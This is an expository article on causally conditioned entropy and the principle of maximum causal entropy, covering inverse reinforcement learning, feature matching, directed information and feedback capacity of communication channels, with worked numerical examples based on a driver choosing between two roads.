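# Causally conditioned entropy and the principle of maximum causal entropy

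## Entropy, sequential decisions and inferring rewards from behaviour

Causally conditioned entropy, or causal entropy, is an information-theoretic measure of how uncertain a sequence of actions is when each action can depend only on what the agent had learned by the time it acted. The principle of maximum causal entropy selects the model of behaviour with the largest causal entropy from all those that reproduce certain averages found in recorded behaviour. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) proposed the principle in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. Its best-known use is inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of its actions. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe maximum causal entropy as the most popular formulation of that task.

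### Entropy and conditional entropy

Claude Shannon defined entropy in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) as a measure of how uncertain an outcome is before anyone learns it. For a random variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x), the entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x).

Entropy is the expected value of −log p(X). Rare outcomes have large values of −log p(X), but the average gives them little weight. Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits, and a two-headed coin has 0 bits. For n outcomes, entropy is largest when all of them are equally likely, in which case it equals log n.

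Shannon derived the formula from three requirements. The measure should vary continuously with the probabilities, grow with the number of equally likely outcomes, and stay the same when a choice is split into two successive choices. For example, three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 have an entropy of 1.459 bits. The same choice can be made in two steps, first settling whether the outcome is the most likely one (1 bit) and then, in the half of cases where it is not, choosing between the other two with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 (0.918 bits). The total is 1 + ½ × 0.918 = 1.459 bits. Only the formula above meets all three requirements, up to the choice of unit. Shannon gave this theorem little weight and thought the definition's real justification lay in its uses. But the third requirement makes entropy convenient for studying behaviour over time, because it allows the uncertainty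 of a whole sequence to be added up one decision at a time.

Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the uncertainty that remains about Y, on average, once X is known. Suppose that someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and that a witness, who is right nine times in ten, reports the result. Before the report the uncertainty is 1 bit, and after it 0.469 bits. The difference, 0.531 bits, is the mutual information between the report and the coin:

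I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

Conditioning cannot raise entropy on average or, equivalently, mutual information is never negative. Shannon's proof combines the identity H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y|X) with the inequality H(X,Y) ≤ H(X) + H(Y), where equality holds only when X and Y are independent. Subtracting H(X) from both right-hand sides gives H(Y|X) ≤ H(Y).

Learning an additional fact never raises entropy on average, though it can in a particular case. Suppose a drawer holds four two-headed coins and one fair coin. A toss of a coin drawn at random comes up tails one time in ten, so its entropy is 0.469 bits. Learning that the coin is fair raises the entropy to 1 bit, but this happens in only one draw out of five. In the other four, the coin is two-headed and the entropy falls to zero, so the conditional entropy is 0.2 bits.

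### Markov decision processes

The usual model of an agent that acts repeatedly is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution for the first state, and the dynamics, which give the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. Many versions also have a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

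A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of taking action a in state s. When an agent follows a policy, the result is a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on, whose probability is

P(s₁) × π(a₁|s₁) × P(s₂|s₁,a₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × …

The factors containing π come from the agent, and the rest come from the world. The value of a policy is its expected total discounted reward, and an optimal policy is one with the highest value.

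Suppose a driver at a junction can take the main road or the back road. The main road always ends at a place M. The back road ends at M half the time and at another place, N, the other half, and the driver cannot tell beforehand which it will be. The policy is a single number b, the probability of taking the back road. There are three possible trajectories: main road to M with probability 1 − b, back road to M with probability b/2, and back road to N with probability b/2.

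Unless two actions tie for best, an optimal policy always picks the same action in a given state. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this seems to make models of optimal behaviour irrelevant to real data, since people act differently on different days in what looks like the same situation. Economists who work with such models usually reply that the decision maker sees something the researcher does not. Either way, a usable model of behaviour needs a way to assign probabilities to actions.

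### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy, but often nobody can write the reward function down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off speed, following distance, distance from pedestrians, a slight preference for the middle lane and much else. Both were competent drivers, but they did not believe they could state the weights. Showing someone how to drive is much easier. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from such demonstrations and looks for the reward function behind them, a problem that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a model of route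 preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Economists had long studied nearly the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, gives the examples of workers choosing between job offers and physicians choosing treatments.

The problem is ill-posed, meaning that the data do not determine the answer. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour whatever. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and proposed heuristics for avoiding the trivial answers, but the ambiguity goes well beyond the trivial ones. For a demonstrator who maximises expected reward plus a bonus for randomising, Kang gives its exact extent. Two reward functions r₁ and r₂ lead to the same policy if and only if some function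 Φ of the state satisfies

r₁(s,a) − r₂(s,a) = Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′) | s,a],

where s′ is the next state. No quantity of data from one environment can narrow this down.

In the two-road example, suppose we change any reward function by adding 2 for arriving at N and subtracting 1 for choosing the back road. (In the formula, Φ is 2 at N and zero elsewhere, with no discounting.) The back road leads to N half the time, so the two changes cancel on average and the driver behaves exactly as before. If roadworks then send everyone on the back road to N, the changes add 1 to the reward for taking it, and a driver who was close to indifferent may switch. An observer who had picked the wrong one of the two reward functions would have predicted every trip correctly until the roadworks began.

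Changing the assumed model of the demonstrator does not remove the difficulty. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) defines the set of rewards compatible with a policy under three models, one of a perfect optimiser and two of agents who randomise, and in each case the set contains more than one reward. Different data can help, although most records of behaviour come from a single environment and a single discount factor. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that an observer can recover the reward up to a constant after seeing the same agent act in two environments that differ enough, or under two discount factors.

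### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng found a way to imitate a demonstrator without knowing the reward. They describe each state by a list of features φ(s), such as whether the car has just collided with another or is in the middle lane, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these, w·φ(s), with unknown weights w. Since the weights are constants, they come outside the expectation:

value of π = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w · E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)].

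The expectation on the right is a list of expected feature totals, and it does not involve the weights. Feature matching requires a policy to produce the same expected totals as the demonstrator. Such a policy therefore has the same value as the demonstrator's policy for every possible w, including the true one.

The two lists of totals need not match exactly. If the absolute weights sum to at most 1 and the lists are within a distance ε of each other, the values differ by at most ε. The number of demonstrations needed to estimate the totals grows only slightly faster than the number of features. If the true reward is not quite a weighted sum of the features, the imitator's shortfall stays in proportion to the largest discrepancy. The argument depends most on the assumption that someone has listed the right features. If the list omits something that matters to the demonstrator, the imitator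 may do arbitrarily badly on it.

Feature matching still does not determine the policy. Suppose the two-road driver makes the trip on Monday and again on Tuesday, and the features are the number of back-road trips and the number of arrivals at N. If the demonstrations average one back-road trip and half an arrival at N over the two days, at least three policies match both averages. The driver could always take the back road on Monday and the main road on Tuesday, flip a fair coin on Monday and repeat that choice on Tuesday, or flip a fair coin each day. All three policies earn the same on average under any reward linear in these features, but they lead to different forecasts of Tuesday's choice.

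*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) starts from the problem that many rewards fit one policy and many policies fit one set of feature totals. Imperfect demonstrations add to the ambiguity, because then usually no optimal policy matches the totals, but many randomising policies do.

### Jaynes's principle

Ziebart and his co-authors chose among the policies that fit by using a rule from physics. Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, argued that when the available information is compatible with many probability distributions, one should adopt the distribution with the highest entropy, which he described as "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". The rule assigns equal probabilities when only the possible outcomes are known. If some averages are also known, it selects the most even distribution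 that matches them.

For the two-day driver, the rule compares the entropy of the pair of choices. The fixed plan has 0 bits of entropy, the repeated coin flip has 1 bit and the two fresh flips have 2 bits, so the rule selects the fresh flips. The two averages give no evidence that Tuesday's choice depends on Monday's, and the selected model has no such dependence.

Gleave and Toyer also mention an argument from prediction, in which a forecaster is scored by log loss, the −log of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. If an opponent can choose the true distribution from among those that fit the data, the maximum entropy forecast has the smallest expected loss in the worst case. In the example, it gives probability 1/4 to each of the four pairs of choices, so its loss is exactly 2 bits whatever the driver does. A forecast that gave probability 1 to the fixed plan would have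 zero loss if right and infinite loss if wrong. The argument supports maximum entropy as a cautious way to forecast, but it does not show that real drivers choose at random.

The first evidence that the rule helps with real behaviour came from a study of taxi drivers. Ziebart and colleagues collected over 100,000 miles of location data from 25 drivers in Pittsburgh and described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. On trips held back for testing, the most likely route under their model shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 75.3 per cent for an earlier method of inferring rewards and 72.4 per cent for the route with the shortest expected travel time. The gains were modest but statistically significant.

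### What to take as known

The Pittsburgh model treated the road network as deterministic, meaning that a driver who turns onto a street is then on that street. All the uncertainty about a trip was therefore about the driver. On the back road, the outcome also depends on chance, so "the entropy" can mean more than one thing.

Suppose the driver takes the back road half the time. At the junction, the choice of road has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the destination reduces this on average. A quarter of the time the car arrives at N, which only the back road reaches, so no uncertainty remains. If it arrives at M, the main road is twice as likely as the back road, and the entropy is 0.918 bits. The average over both destinations is 0.689 bits. A third candidate is the entropy of the entire trip, road and destination together. This is 1.5 bits, because the back road is taken half the time and then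 leads to M or N with equal probability, which adds half a bit on average.

Jaynes's principle is to maximise entropy, but it does not specify which of these entropies to use. The choice of entropy also affects the inferred reward, because an observer can infer payoffs from choices only under assumptions about the dynamics, the available options and what the chooser knew, as *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route-choice research, observes. To measure the uncertainty in the driver's choice, the observer therefore has to decide what to take as known.

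## Causally conditioned probability and the chain rule for entropy

The driver in the two-road example chooses a road before learning where it will lead. Causal conditioning keeps to this order by letting the probability of each action depend only on what the agent has already seen and done. Gerhard Kramer introduced it in a 1998 dissertation on communication channels with feedback.

### Conditioning in order of time

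Let S^T stand for the states S₁, …, S_T and A^T for the actions A₁, …, A_T. The agent sees S₁, takes A₁, sees S₂, takes A₂ and so on. The causally conditioned probability of the actions is a product with one factor for each action:

P(A^T||S^T) = ∏ₜ P(Aₜ | S₁,…,Sₜ, A₁,…,Aₜ₋₁).

Together the factors make up the agent's policy, which here may depend on the whole history and not only on the current state. Ziebart and colleagues call the states side information, meaning variables that a model of behaviour conditions on but does not predict. The states have a product of their own,

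P(S^T||A^{T-1}) = ∏ₜ P(Sₜ | S₁,…,Sₜ₋₁, A₁,…,Aₜ₋₁),

whose factors are the dynamics. The actions stop at T−1 because the last action comes after the last state.

The ordinary conditional probability is also a product over the actions:

P(A^T|S^T) = ∏ₜ P(Aₜ | S₁,…,S_T, A₁,…,Aₜ₋₁).

Here every factor contains the entire state sequence, including states that came after the action. With two steps, the products are

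P(A₁,A₂||S₁,S₂) = P(A₁|S₁) × P(A₂|S₁,A₁,S₂)

P(A₁,A₂|S₁,S₂) = P(A₁|S₁,S₂) × P(A₂|S₁,A₁,S₂).

They differ only in the first factor, since no state follows the second action.

In the two-road example, S₁ is the junction, A₁ is the choice of road and S₂ is the place of arrival. There is no second action. If the driver picks each road half the time, the probabilities are as follows.

| Road and arrival | Road, causally conditioned on arrival | Arrival, given road | Whole trip | Road, given arrival |
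|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road, M | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Back road, M | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Main road, N | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Back road, N | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |

The causally conditioned probability is 1/2 in every row because the driver's choice cannot depend on where the road turns out to lead. The last column describes what someone could infer about the road after seeing where the car arrives. A car at N must have come by the back road, even though the driver was not certain to take it.

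One row describes a trip that never happens, from the main road to N, but its causally conditioned probability is 1/2. This is the probability that the driver would take the main road if something outside the driver's control were going to put the car at N whichever road the driver chose. Causal conditioning can therefore also be read as an intervention.

### What makes it a probability

For any fixed state sequence, the causally conditioned probabilities of all the possible action sequences sum to one. With two steps, the proof is to sum over the second action first:

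Σ P(a₁|s₁) P(a₂|s₁,a₁,s₂) = Σ P(a₁|s₁) = 1.

The sum on the left runs over both actions, and the next sum runs over a₁ alone. In *Finite State Channels with Time-Invariant Deterministic Feedback*, Permuter, Weissman and Goldsmith prove the general case by removing the last action, then the one before it, and so on.

The same step recovers the policy from the product. Summing P(A^T||S^T) over the last action gives P(A^{T-1}||S^{T-1}), and dividing the first by the second gives the last factor. Repeating this gives the other factors. Permuter and Zuaretz (2009), in *Multi-User Information Theory*, limit the result to histories with positive probability, which rules out division by zero. Choosing a policy is therefore equivalent to choosing a causally conditioned distribution, except at histories that never occur.

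A conditional distribution over actions comes from a policy only if, after summing out the later actions, the probability of the earlier actions does not depend on later states. The last column of the table fails this test, since the probability of the back road is 1/3 if the car arrives at M and 1 if it arrives at N. The test is a set of linear equations in the probabilities, so the causally conditioned distributions form a polyhedron, a set with flat sides. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *Directed Information* to show that some optimisation problems over these distributions are convex.

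### Separating the agent from the world

The chain rule of probability expands a joint probability in any order. In the order of events, two steps give

P(S₁,A₁,S₂,A₂) = P(S₁) × P(A₁|S₁) × P(S₂|S₁,A₁) × P(A₂|S₁,A₁,S₂).

The second and fourth factors are P(A₁,A₂||S₁,S₂), and the first and third are P(S₁,S₂||A₁). The same regrouping works for any number of steps:

P(A^T,S^T) = P(A^T||S^T) × P(S^T||A^{T-1}).

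This holds for every joint distribution, whether or not the process is Markov. Conversely, as Permuter and Zuaretz point out, any product of two such causally conditioned distributions is a valid joint distribution. An observer can therefore combine any policy with any dynamics, and vary the policy while holding the dynamics fixed.

The usual factorisation, P(A^T|S^T) × P(S^T), does not have this advantage. Suppose the driver starts taking the back road 80 per cent of the time instead of 50. The probability of arriving at N rises from 0.25 to 0.4, and the probability that a car at M came by the back road rises from 1/3 to 2/3. Both factors change although only the driver's behaviour changed, whereas P(S^T||A^{T-1}) in the causal factorisation stays the same.

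Dividing the causal factorisation by P(S^T) shows how the two kinds of conditioning are related:

P(A^T|S^T) = P(A^T||S^T) × P(S^T||A^{T-1}) / P(S^T).

The fraction is the probability of the states given the actions taken, divided by their overall probability. For the back road and N it is (1/2)/(1/4) = 2, and multiplying the driver's 1/2 by 2 gives the observer's 1. So P(A^T||S^T) equals P(A^T,S^T)/P(S^T) only when the fraction is 1. It is 1 for a commuter who looks at the sky each morning and decides whether to carry an umbrella. The decision may depend on the weather, and tomorrow's weather on today's, but the umbrella does not affect the weather.

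### Causal entropy

Causal entropy is the expected value of −log P(A^T||S^T). Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, it has one term for each action:

H(A^T||S^T) = Σₜ H(Aₜ | S₁,…,Sₜ, A₁,…,Aₜ₋₁).

The expectation is over trajectories as they actually occur, so the impossible trip from the main road to N has no weight in it. Taking −log and then the expectation on both sides of the causal factorisation gives a chain rule for entropy:

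H(A^T,S^T) = H(A^T||S^T) + H(S^T||A^{T-1}).

With two steps this is

H(A₁,A₂,S₁,S₂) = [H(A₁|S₁) + H(A₂|S₁,A₁,S₂)] + [H(S₁) + H(S₂|S₁,A₁)].

The first bracket is the uncertainty in the agent's choices, and the second is the uncertainty in how the world responds. If the driver chooses between the two roads at even odds, the first bracket is 1 bit. The second is 0.5 bits, which is what the back road's uncertain destination adds on average. The total for the trip is 1.5 bits.

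The ordinary chain rule, H(A,S) = H(S) + H(A|S), divides the same 1.5 bits differently. The car arrives at M with probability 3/4 and at N with probability 1/4, so the arrival point has an entropy of 0.811 bits. The conditional entropy of the choice of road given the arrival point is therefore 1.5 − 0.811 = 0.689 bits.

Suppose instead that the back road always led to N. The driver's causal entropy would still be 1 bit, and the dynamics would add no entropy, so the joint entropy would also be 1 bit. But the conditional entropy would be zero, because the place of arrival would determine which road the driver had taken. In general, when the start is fixed and the dynamics are deterministic, the entropy of the trajectory equals the causal entropy, even when the conditional entropy is lower.

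### Upper and lower bounds

Causal entropy always lies between the conditional entropy of the actions and their plain entropy:

H(A^T|S^T) ≤ H(A^T||S^T) ≤ H(A^T).

All three quantities are sums over the actions, where the term for Aₜ is an entropy conditioned on the earlier actions. The conditional entropy also conditions on every state, the causal entropy on the states up to time t, and the plain entropy on no states. Additional conditioning cannot raise entropy on average, so the inequalities hold term by term.

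The right-hand inequality is an equality when the states so far never help predict the next action once the earlier actions are known. In the two-road driver example, both sides equal 1 bit because the only state before the choice is the junction.

To see when the left-hand inequality is an equality, set the two chain rules for H(A,S) equal to each other and rearrange:

H(A^T||S^T) − H(A^T|S^T) = H(S^T) − H(S^T||A^{T-1}).

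The right-hand side sums over time how much knowing the earlier actions reduces uncertainty about each new state. It is zero only if every state is independent of the earlier actions given the earlier states. Amblard and Michel (2009), in *Relating Granger causality to directed information theory for networks of stochastic processes*, define the absence of feedback by a condition of this form. The commuter with the umbrella satisfies this condition. For the two-road driver, the difference is 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits.

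All three entropies differ if we extend the example so that the driver always calls home on arriving at N and never on arriving at M. The actions are now the choice of road and whether to call.

- The plain entropy is 1.5 bits, because the possible records are main road and no call (probability 1/2), back road and no call (1/4), and back road and a call (1/4).
- The causal entropy is still 1 bit, because the call is certain once the driver knows where the car is.
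- The conditional entropy is still 0.689 bits.

The first two values differ by 0.5 bits, which measures how much the states inform the actions. The last two differ by 0.311 bits, which measures how much the actions inform later states. Both differences are instances of directed information, the quantity for which Kramer developed causal conditioning.

### Before or after the current state

The definition of causal entropy used so far lets each action depend on the current state. Some authors instead condition Aₜ only on S₁, …, Sₜ₋₁ and the earlier actions, which is usually written P(A^T||S^{T-1}). Permuter and Zuaretz treat this as the same definition applied to the state sequence delayed by one step, with a dummy symbol in the first position.

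*The Information Flow and Capacity of Channels with Noisy Feedback* (Li and Elia, 2011) avoids confusion by making the time order part of the definition. In the order S₁, A₁, S₂, A₂, the factor for each action conditions on the current state, but the factor for each state does not condition on the current action. The order A₁, S₁, A₂, S₂ reverses this.

Stopping one step earlier can only raise the causal entropy. The increase is

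H(A^T||S^{T-1}) − H(A^T||S^T) = Σₜ I(Aₜ; Sₜ | S₁,…,Sₜ₋₁, A₁,…,Aₜ₋₁),

which Amblard and Michel call the instantaneous information exchange. For the driver who calls home from N, it is half a bit. Given only the junction and the road, the call has an average entropy of 0.5 bits, so the causal entropy rises from 1 bit to 1.5. But the driver is in no doubt about when to call. The additional half bit comes from the chance outcome of the back road.

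The same thing happens in a Markov decision process whenever chance affects the next state and the policy reacts to the outcome. Tiomkin and Tishby (2017), in *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value in Markov Decision Processes*, show that the factors are P(Aₜ|Sₜ) when they are conditioned on the current state and P(Aₜ|Sₜ₋₁,Aₜ₋₁) when they are not. The second expression averages the policy over the states that might have come next, so it mixes the agent's randomness with the world's. It is appropriate if the agent must act before seeing the current state, as the driver would if the call had to be made on the way.

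The conventions must also match within a calculation, because the chain rule holds only if exactly one of the two sequences conditions on the other's current value. For the driver who calls home, the two entropies should add up to 1.5 bits. If both sequences condition on the other's current value, the total is only 1 bit, because the call reveals the place of arrival and the dynamics seem to contribute nothing. If neither does, the total is 2 bits.

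This kind of mistake is easy to make because the same symbols can stand for either convention. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon, 2021) defines p(y^T||x^T) as a product that stops at the previous x, but then equates H(Y^T) − H(Y^T||X^T) with a sum of terms that include the current x. Under that definition, the two sides are equal only if the instantaneous exchange is zero.

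### Markov policies and discounting

In a Markov decision process, a policy usually depends only on the current state and perhaps the time. The factor for each action is then πₜ(Aₜ|Sₜ), and the causal entropy becomes

H(A^T||S^T) = Σₜ H(Aₜ|Sₜ).

Each term is the entropy of the policy in a given state, averaged over the states the agent might be in at time t. The dynamics therefore still affect causal entropy, because they influence how often the agent reaches each state. Suppose the two-road driver flips a coin at N to choose between two streets, and has no choice to make at M. The driver reaches N a quarter of the time, so the causal entropy is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 bits. If roadworks divert all back-road traffic to N, the causal entropy rises to 1.5 bits, although the policy is the same.

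The simplification requires the policy to be Markov, and Markov dynamics alone are not enough. The driver who flips a coin on Monday and repeats the choice on Tuesday shows why. On each day, the choice of road has 1 bit of entropy given that the driver is at the junction, so the formula gives 2 bits. The true causal entropy is 1 bit, because Monday's choice determines Tuesday's. For policies with memory, the sum of H(Aₜ|Sₜ) is only an upper bound on the causal entropy.

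When rewards are discounted, Gleave and Toyer discount the entropy as well:

Σₜ γᵗ H(Aₜ|Sₜ), with t starting at 0.

They do this partly to treat entropy and reward alike, and partly because the undiscounted sum may grow without limit if the process never ends. With n actions and γ below 1, the discounted sum is at most log n / (1 − γ). For two actions and γ = 0.9, this is 10 bits. An endless process can also be handled by dividing the causal entropy by the number of steps. For stationary processes, whose statistics do not change over time, Tsur and colleagues show that this average converges to the entropy of a single action given the present state and the whole past.

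Discounted causal entropy is no longer the expected −log of a probability. It also violates Shannon's requirement that splitting a choice into stages should not change its entropy. With γ = 0.9, two fair coin flips in successive steps count for 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 bits, but the same four-way choice made entirely in the first step counts for 2. The chain rule still holds if the entropy of the dynamics is discounted in the same way, but the total is then a discounted sum over steps. This sum equals the Shannon entropy of the trajectory when γ = 1 and can be lower otherwise.

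## Directed information and communication channels with feedback

The two-road driver's causal entropy exceeds the conditional entropy by 0.311 bits. This difference is an example of directed information, which measures how much information one sequence provides about another in time order. Communication theorists developed directed information and causal conditioning to study systems in which each party reacts to the other.

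### From Marko to Kramer

Mutual information is symmetric, so it cannot show which of two parties has more influence on the other. In the 1960s Hans Marko, a German professor of communications, began to develop a theory that could show this. He published an account of it in English in 1973. In this theory, two parties each produce a sequence of symbols, and each new symbol may depend on everything either party has produced so far.

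As Tsur and colleagues explain, Marko measured the uncertainty about Y's next symbol in two ways. Given only Y's own past, it is Y's total information. Given the past of both parties, it is Y's free information. Marko's name for the difference was the directed transinformation from X to Y:

I(X^n; Yₙ₊₁ | Y^n) = H(Yₙ₊₁ | Y^n) − H(Yₙ₊₁ | X^n, Y^n),

in the limit as n grows. Free information is therefore the causal entropy of Y per step, in the version that leaves out the other party's current symbol.

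Marko applied the theory to the interaction of two monkeys, with their actions as the symbols, and distinguished two patterns of dominance. A "dictator" has more free information than the other animal and transmits more than it receives. In the "hero" pattern, the two animals have about the same free information, but more information flows in one direction than in the other. In *Gruppenverhalten von Totenkopfaffen unter besonderer Berücksichtigung der Kommunikationstheorie*, Mayer (1971) used the theory to study squirrel monkeys and observed two typical strategies while dominance passed from one animal to another. The behaviour was close to a fourth-order Markov chain, meaning that the last four actions predicted the next one about as well as the whole history did.

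James Massey gave directed information its present form in a 1990 conference paper about channels with feedback, and described it as a slight modification of Marko's definition. *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy* (2021), a notebook page by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, compares the two definitions. Massey summed the information over a finite number of steps instead of taking a limit, and included X's current symbol as well as the earlier ones. Kramer's 1998 dissertation supplied the causally conditioned probabilities and entropies that make directed information easier to work with.

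### Why mutual information fails with feedback

A communication channel turns each input symbol from a sender into an output symbol for a receiver, usually with some chance of error. Its capacity is the highest rate, in bits per use, at which a sender can transmit long messages with as small a probability of error as desired. In a memoryless channel, each output depends only on the current input. Shannon proved that the capacity of such a channel is the maximum of the mutual information I(X;Y) over all input distributions.

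In a channel with feedback, the sender sees each output before choosing the next input. The message is chosen first, followed by X₁, Y₁, X₂, Y₂ and so on up to Yₙ, and then the receiver decodes the message. By the chain rule, the joint distribution of inputs and outputs is the product of the sender's rule for choosing inputs, P(x^n||y^{n-1}), and the channel's distribution, P(y^n||x^n). The inputs correspond to an agent's actions, and the outputs to the states that follow them.

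When inputs may depend on earlier outputs, the largest mutual information between inputs and outputs can exceed the channel's capacity. Permuter and colleagues give a simple example in which every output is a fair coin toss, whatever the input. Nobody can send anything through this channel, so its capacity is zero. If the sender starts with 0 and then always repeats the last output, the inputs over three uses are 0, Y₁, Y₂ and the outputs are Y₁, Y₂, Y₃. The two sequences have two coin tosses in common, so their mutual information is 2 bits. Over n uses it is n − 1 bits, which is close to 1 bit per use when n is large.

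The chain rule for mutual information shows where these bits come from:

I(X^n;Y^n) = Σᵢ I(X^n; Yᵢ | Y^{i-1}).

The term for Yᵢ contains the whole input sequence, including Xᵢ₊₁, which is a copy of Yᵢ. *The Capacity of Channels with Feedback* (Tatikonda and Mitter, 2006) quotes Massey's remark that "statistical dependence, unlike causality, has no inherent directivity".

They also warn against using P(y^n|x^n) to describe a channel with feedback. In the example, P(y^n|x^n) makes every output except the last certain, because the next input reveals it. This certainty comes from the sender's rule, so a different rule would give a different P(y^n|x^n). The correct description of the channel is P(y^n||x^n), which assigns probability 1/2^n to every sequence of outputs whatever the sender does.

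### Directed information

Massey's definition removes the future inputs from each term:

I(X^n→Y^n) = Σᵢ I(X^i; Yᵢ | Y^{i-1}).

Each term measures what the inputs so far reveal about the current output, beyond what the earlier outputs had already revealed. It equals H(Yᵢ|Y^{i-1}) − H(Yᵢ|X^i,Y^{i-1}), and adding up these differences gives

I(X^n→Y^n) = H(Y^n) − H(Y^n||X^n).

Mutual information, H(Y^n) − H(Y^n|X^n), differs from directed information only in using ordinary instead of causal conditioning. For the coin-tossing channel, H(Y^n) and H(Y^n||X^n) are both n bits, so the directed information is zero whatever rule the sender uses.

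Other fields use measures closely related to directed information. Transfer entropy, which Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000, measures how much information a fixed number of X's past values provide about Y's next value, given a fixed number of Y's own past values. In econometrics, X "Granger-causes" Y if X's past improves predictions of Y. Tsur and colleagues note that for jointly Gaussian stationary processes, the usual measure of Granger causality equals directed information up to a constant factor. Better prediction does not establish causation, since a barometer improves forecasts of rain without causing the rain. In *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy*, Shalizi hesitates to treat any of these measures as a definition of causality, because they seem to ignore common causes.

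### The conservation law

Inputs inform outputs through the channel, and outputs inform later inputs through the feedback. The directed information carried by the feedback is

I(Y^{n-1}→X^n) = Σᵢ I(Y^{i-1}; Xᵢ | X^{i-1}) = H(X^n) − H(X^n||Y^{n-1}).

According to Massey's conservation law, the two directions add up to the mutual information:

I(X^n;Y^n) = I(X^n→Y^n) + I(Y^{n-1}→X^n).

Marko had already discussed a conservation of information, and James Massey and his son Peter published the law in this form in 2005. The proof starts from the identity

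I(X^n;Y^n) = H(X^n) + H(Y^n) − H(X^n,Y^n).

By the chain rule for causal entropy, the joint entropy H(X^n,Y^n) is H(Y^n||X^n) + H(X^n||Y^{n-1}). Substituting this and regrouping gives

I(X^n;Y^n) = [H(Y^n) − H(Y^n||X^n)] + [H(X^n) − H(X^n||Y^{n-1})],

and the two brackets are the two directed informations.

For the coin-tossing channel, all n − 1 bits flow from the outputs back to the inputs. The information flowing in either direction cannot be negative, so directed information never exceeds mutual information. Tatikonda and Mitter point out that directed and mutual information are equal if and only if there is no feedback, meaning that earlier outputs do not help predict an input once the earlier inputs are known.

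### What actions reveal through later states

In a Markov decision process, each state comes before the action taken in it, so the conservation law becomes

I(A^T;S^T) = I(S^T→A^T) + I(A^{T-1}→S^T).

The left-hand side is H(A^T) − H(A^T|S^T), and the first term on the right is H(A^T) − H(A^T||S^T). Subtracting this term from both sides gives

H(A^T||S^T) − H(A^T|S^T) = I(A^{T-1}→S^T) = Σₜ I(A^{t-1}; Sₜ | S^{t-1}).

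Conditional entropy is therefore lower than causal entropy by exactly the information that actions provide about later states. In the two-road example, the difference is 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits, which is the information that the choice of road provides about the place of arrival.

For the driver who calls home from N, 0.5 bits of information flow from states to actions and 0.311 bits flow from actions to later states. Their sum, 0.811 bits, is the mutual information.

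Tatikonda and Mitter also express directed information as an average log ratio. The numerator is the probability of the inputs given all the outputs, and the denominator is the probability with which the sender chose them. For the original driver, who makes no calls, this is the average of log P(a|s)/P(a||s):

- On half of all trips, the driver takes the main road to M, and the ratio is (2/3)/(1/2) = 4/3.
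- On a quarter, the driver takes the back road to M, and the ratio is (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3.
- On the remaining quarter, the driver takes the back road to N, and the ratio is 1/(1/2) = 2.

The average is ½ log 4/3 + ¼ log 2/3 + ¼ log 2 = 0.2075 − 0.1462 + 0.25 = 0.3113 bits. It also measures the difference between observing the states and setting them from outside.

### Feedback capacity

Massey used directed information to limit what any sender can achieve with feedback. If the message is W, the receiver learns

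I(W;Y^n) = Σᵢ I(W; Yᵢ | Y^{i-1})

bits about it from the outputs. Suppose the message and the earlier outputs determine each input. Then replacing W by the pair (W, X^i) in each term changes nothing. The message affects the outputs only through the inputs, so it can also be dropped from the pair. This leaves I(X^i; Yᵢ | Y^{i-1}), and the sum is the directed information. If the sender also randomises, I(W;Y^n) can be lower than the directed information but not higher. The capacity is therefore at most

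lim (1/n) max I(X^n→Y^n),

where the maximum is over all the sender's possible rules, P(x^n||y^{n-1}).

For a memoryless channel, this bound equals the capacity without feedback. This agrees with Shannon's 1956 theorem, presented in lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, that feedback does not increase the capacity of a memoryless channel. Feedback can still shorten delays and simplify the encoder.

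Massey's bound also equals the capacity of some channels with memory. Permuter and colleagues prove this for finite-state channels, whose outputs depend on both the inputs and an internal state with finitely many possible values, if the inputs do not affect the state and the influence of the initial state fades over time.

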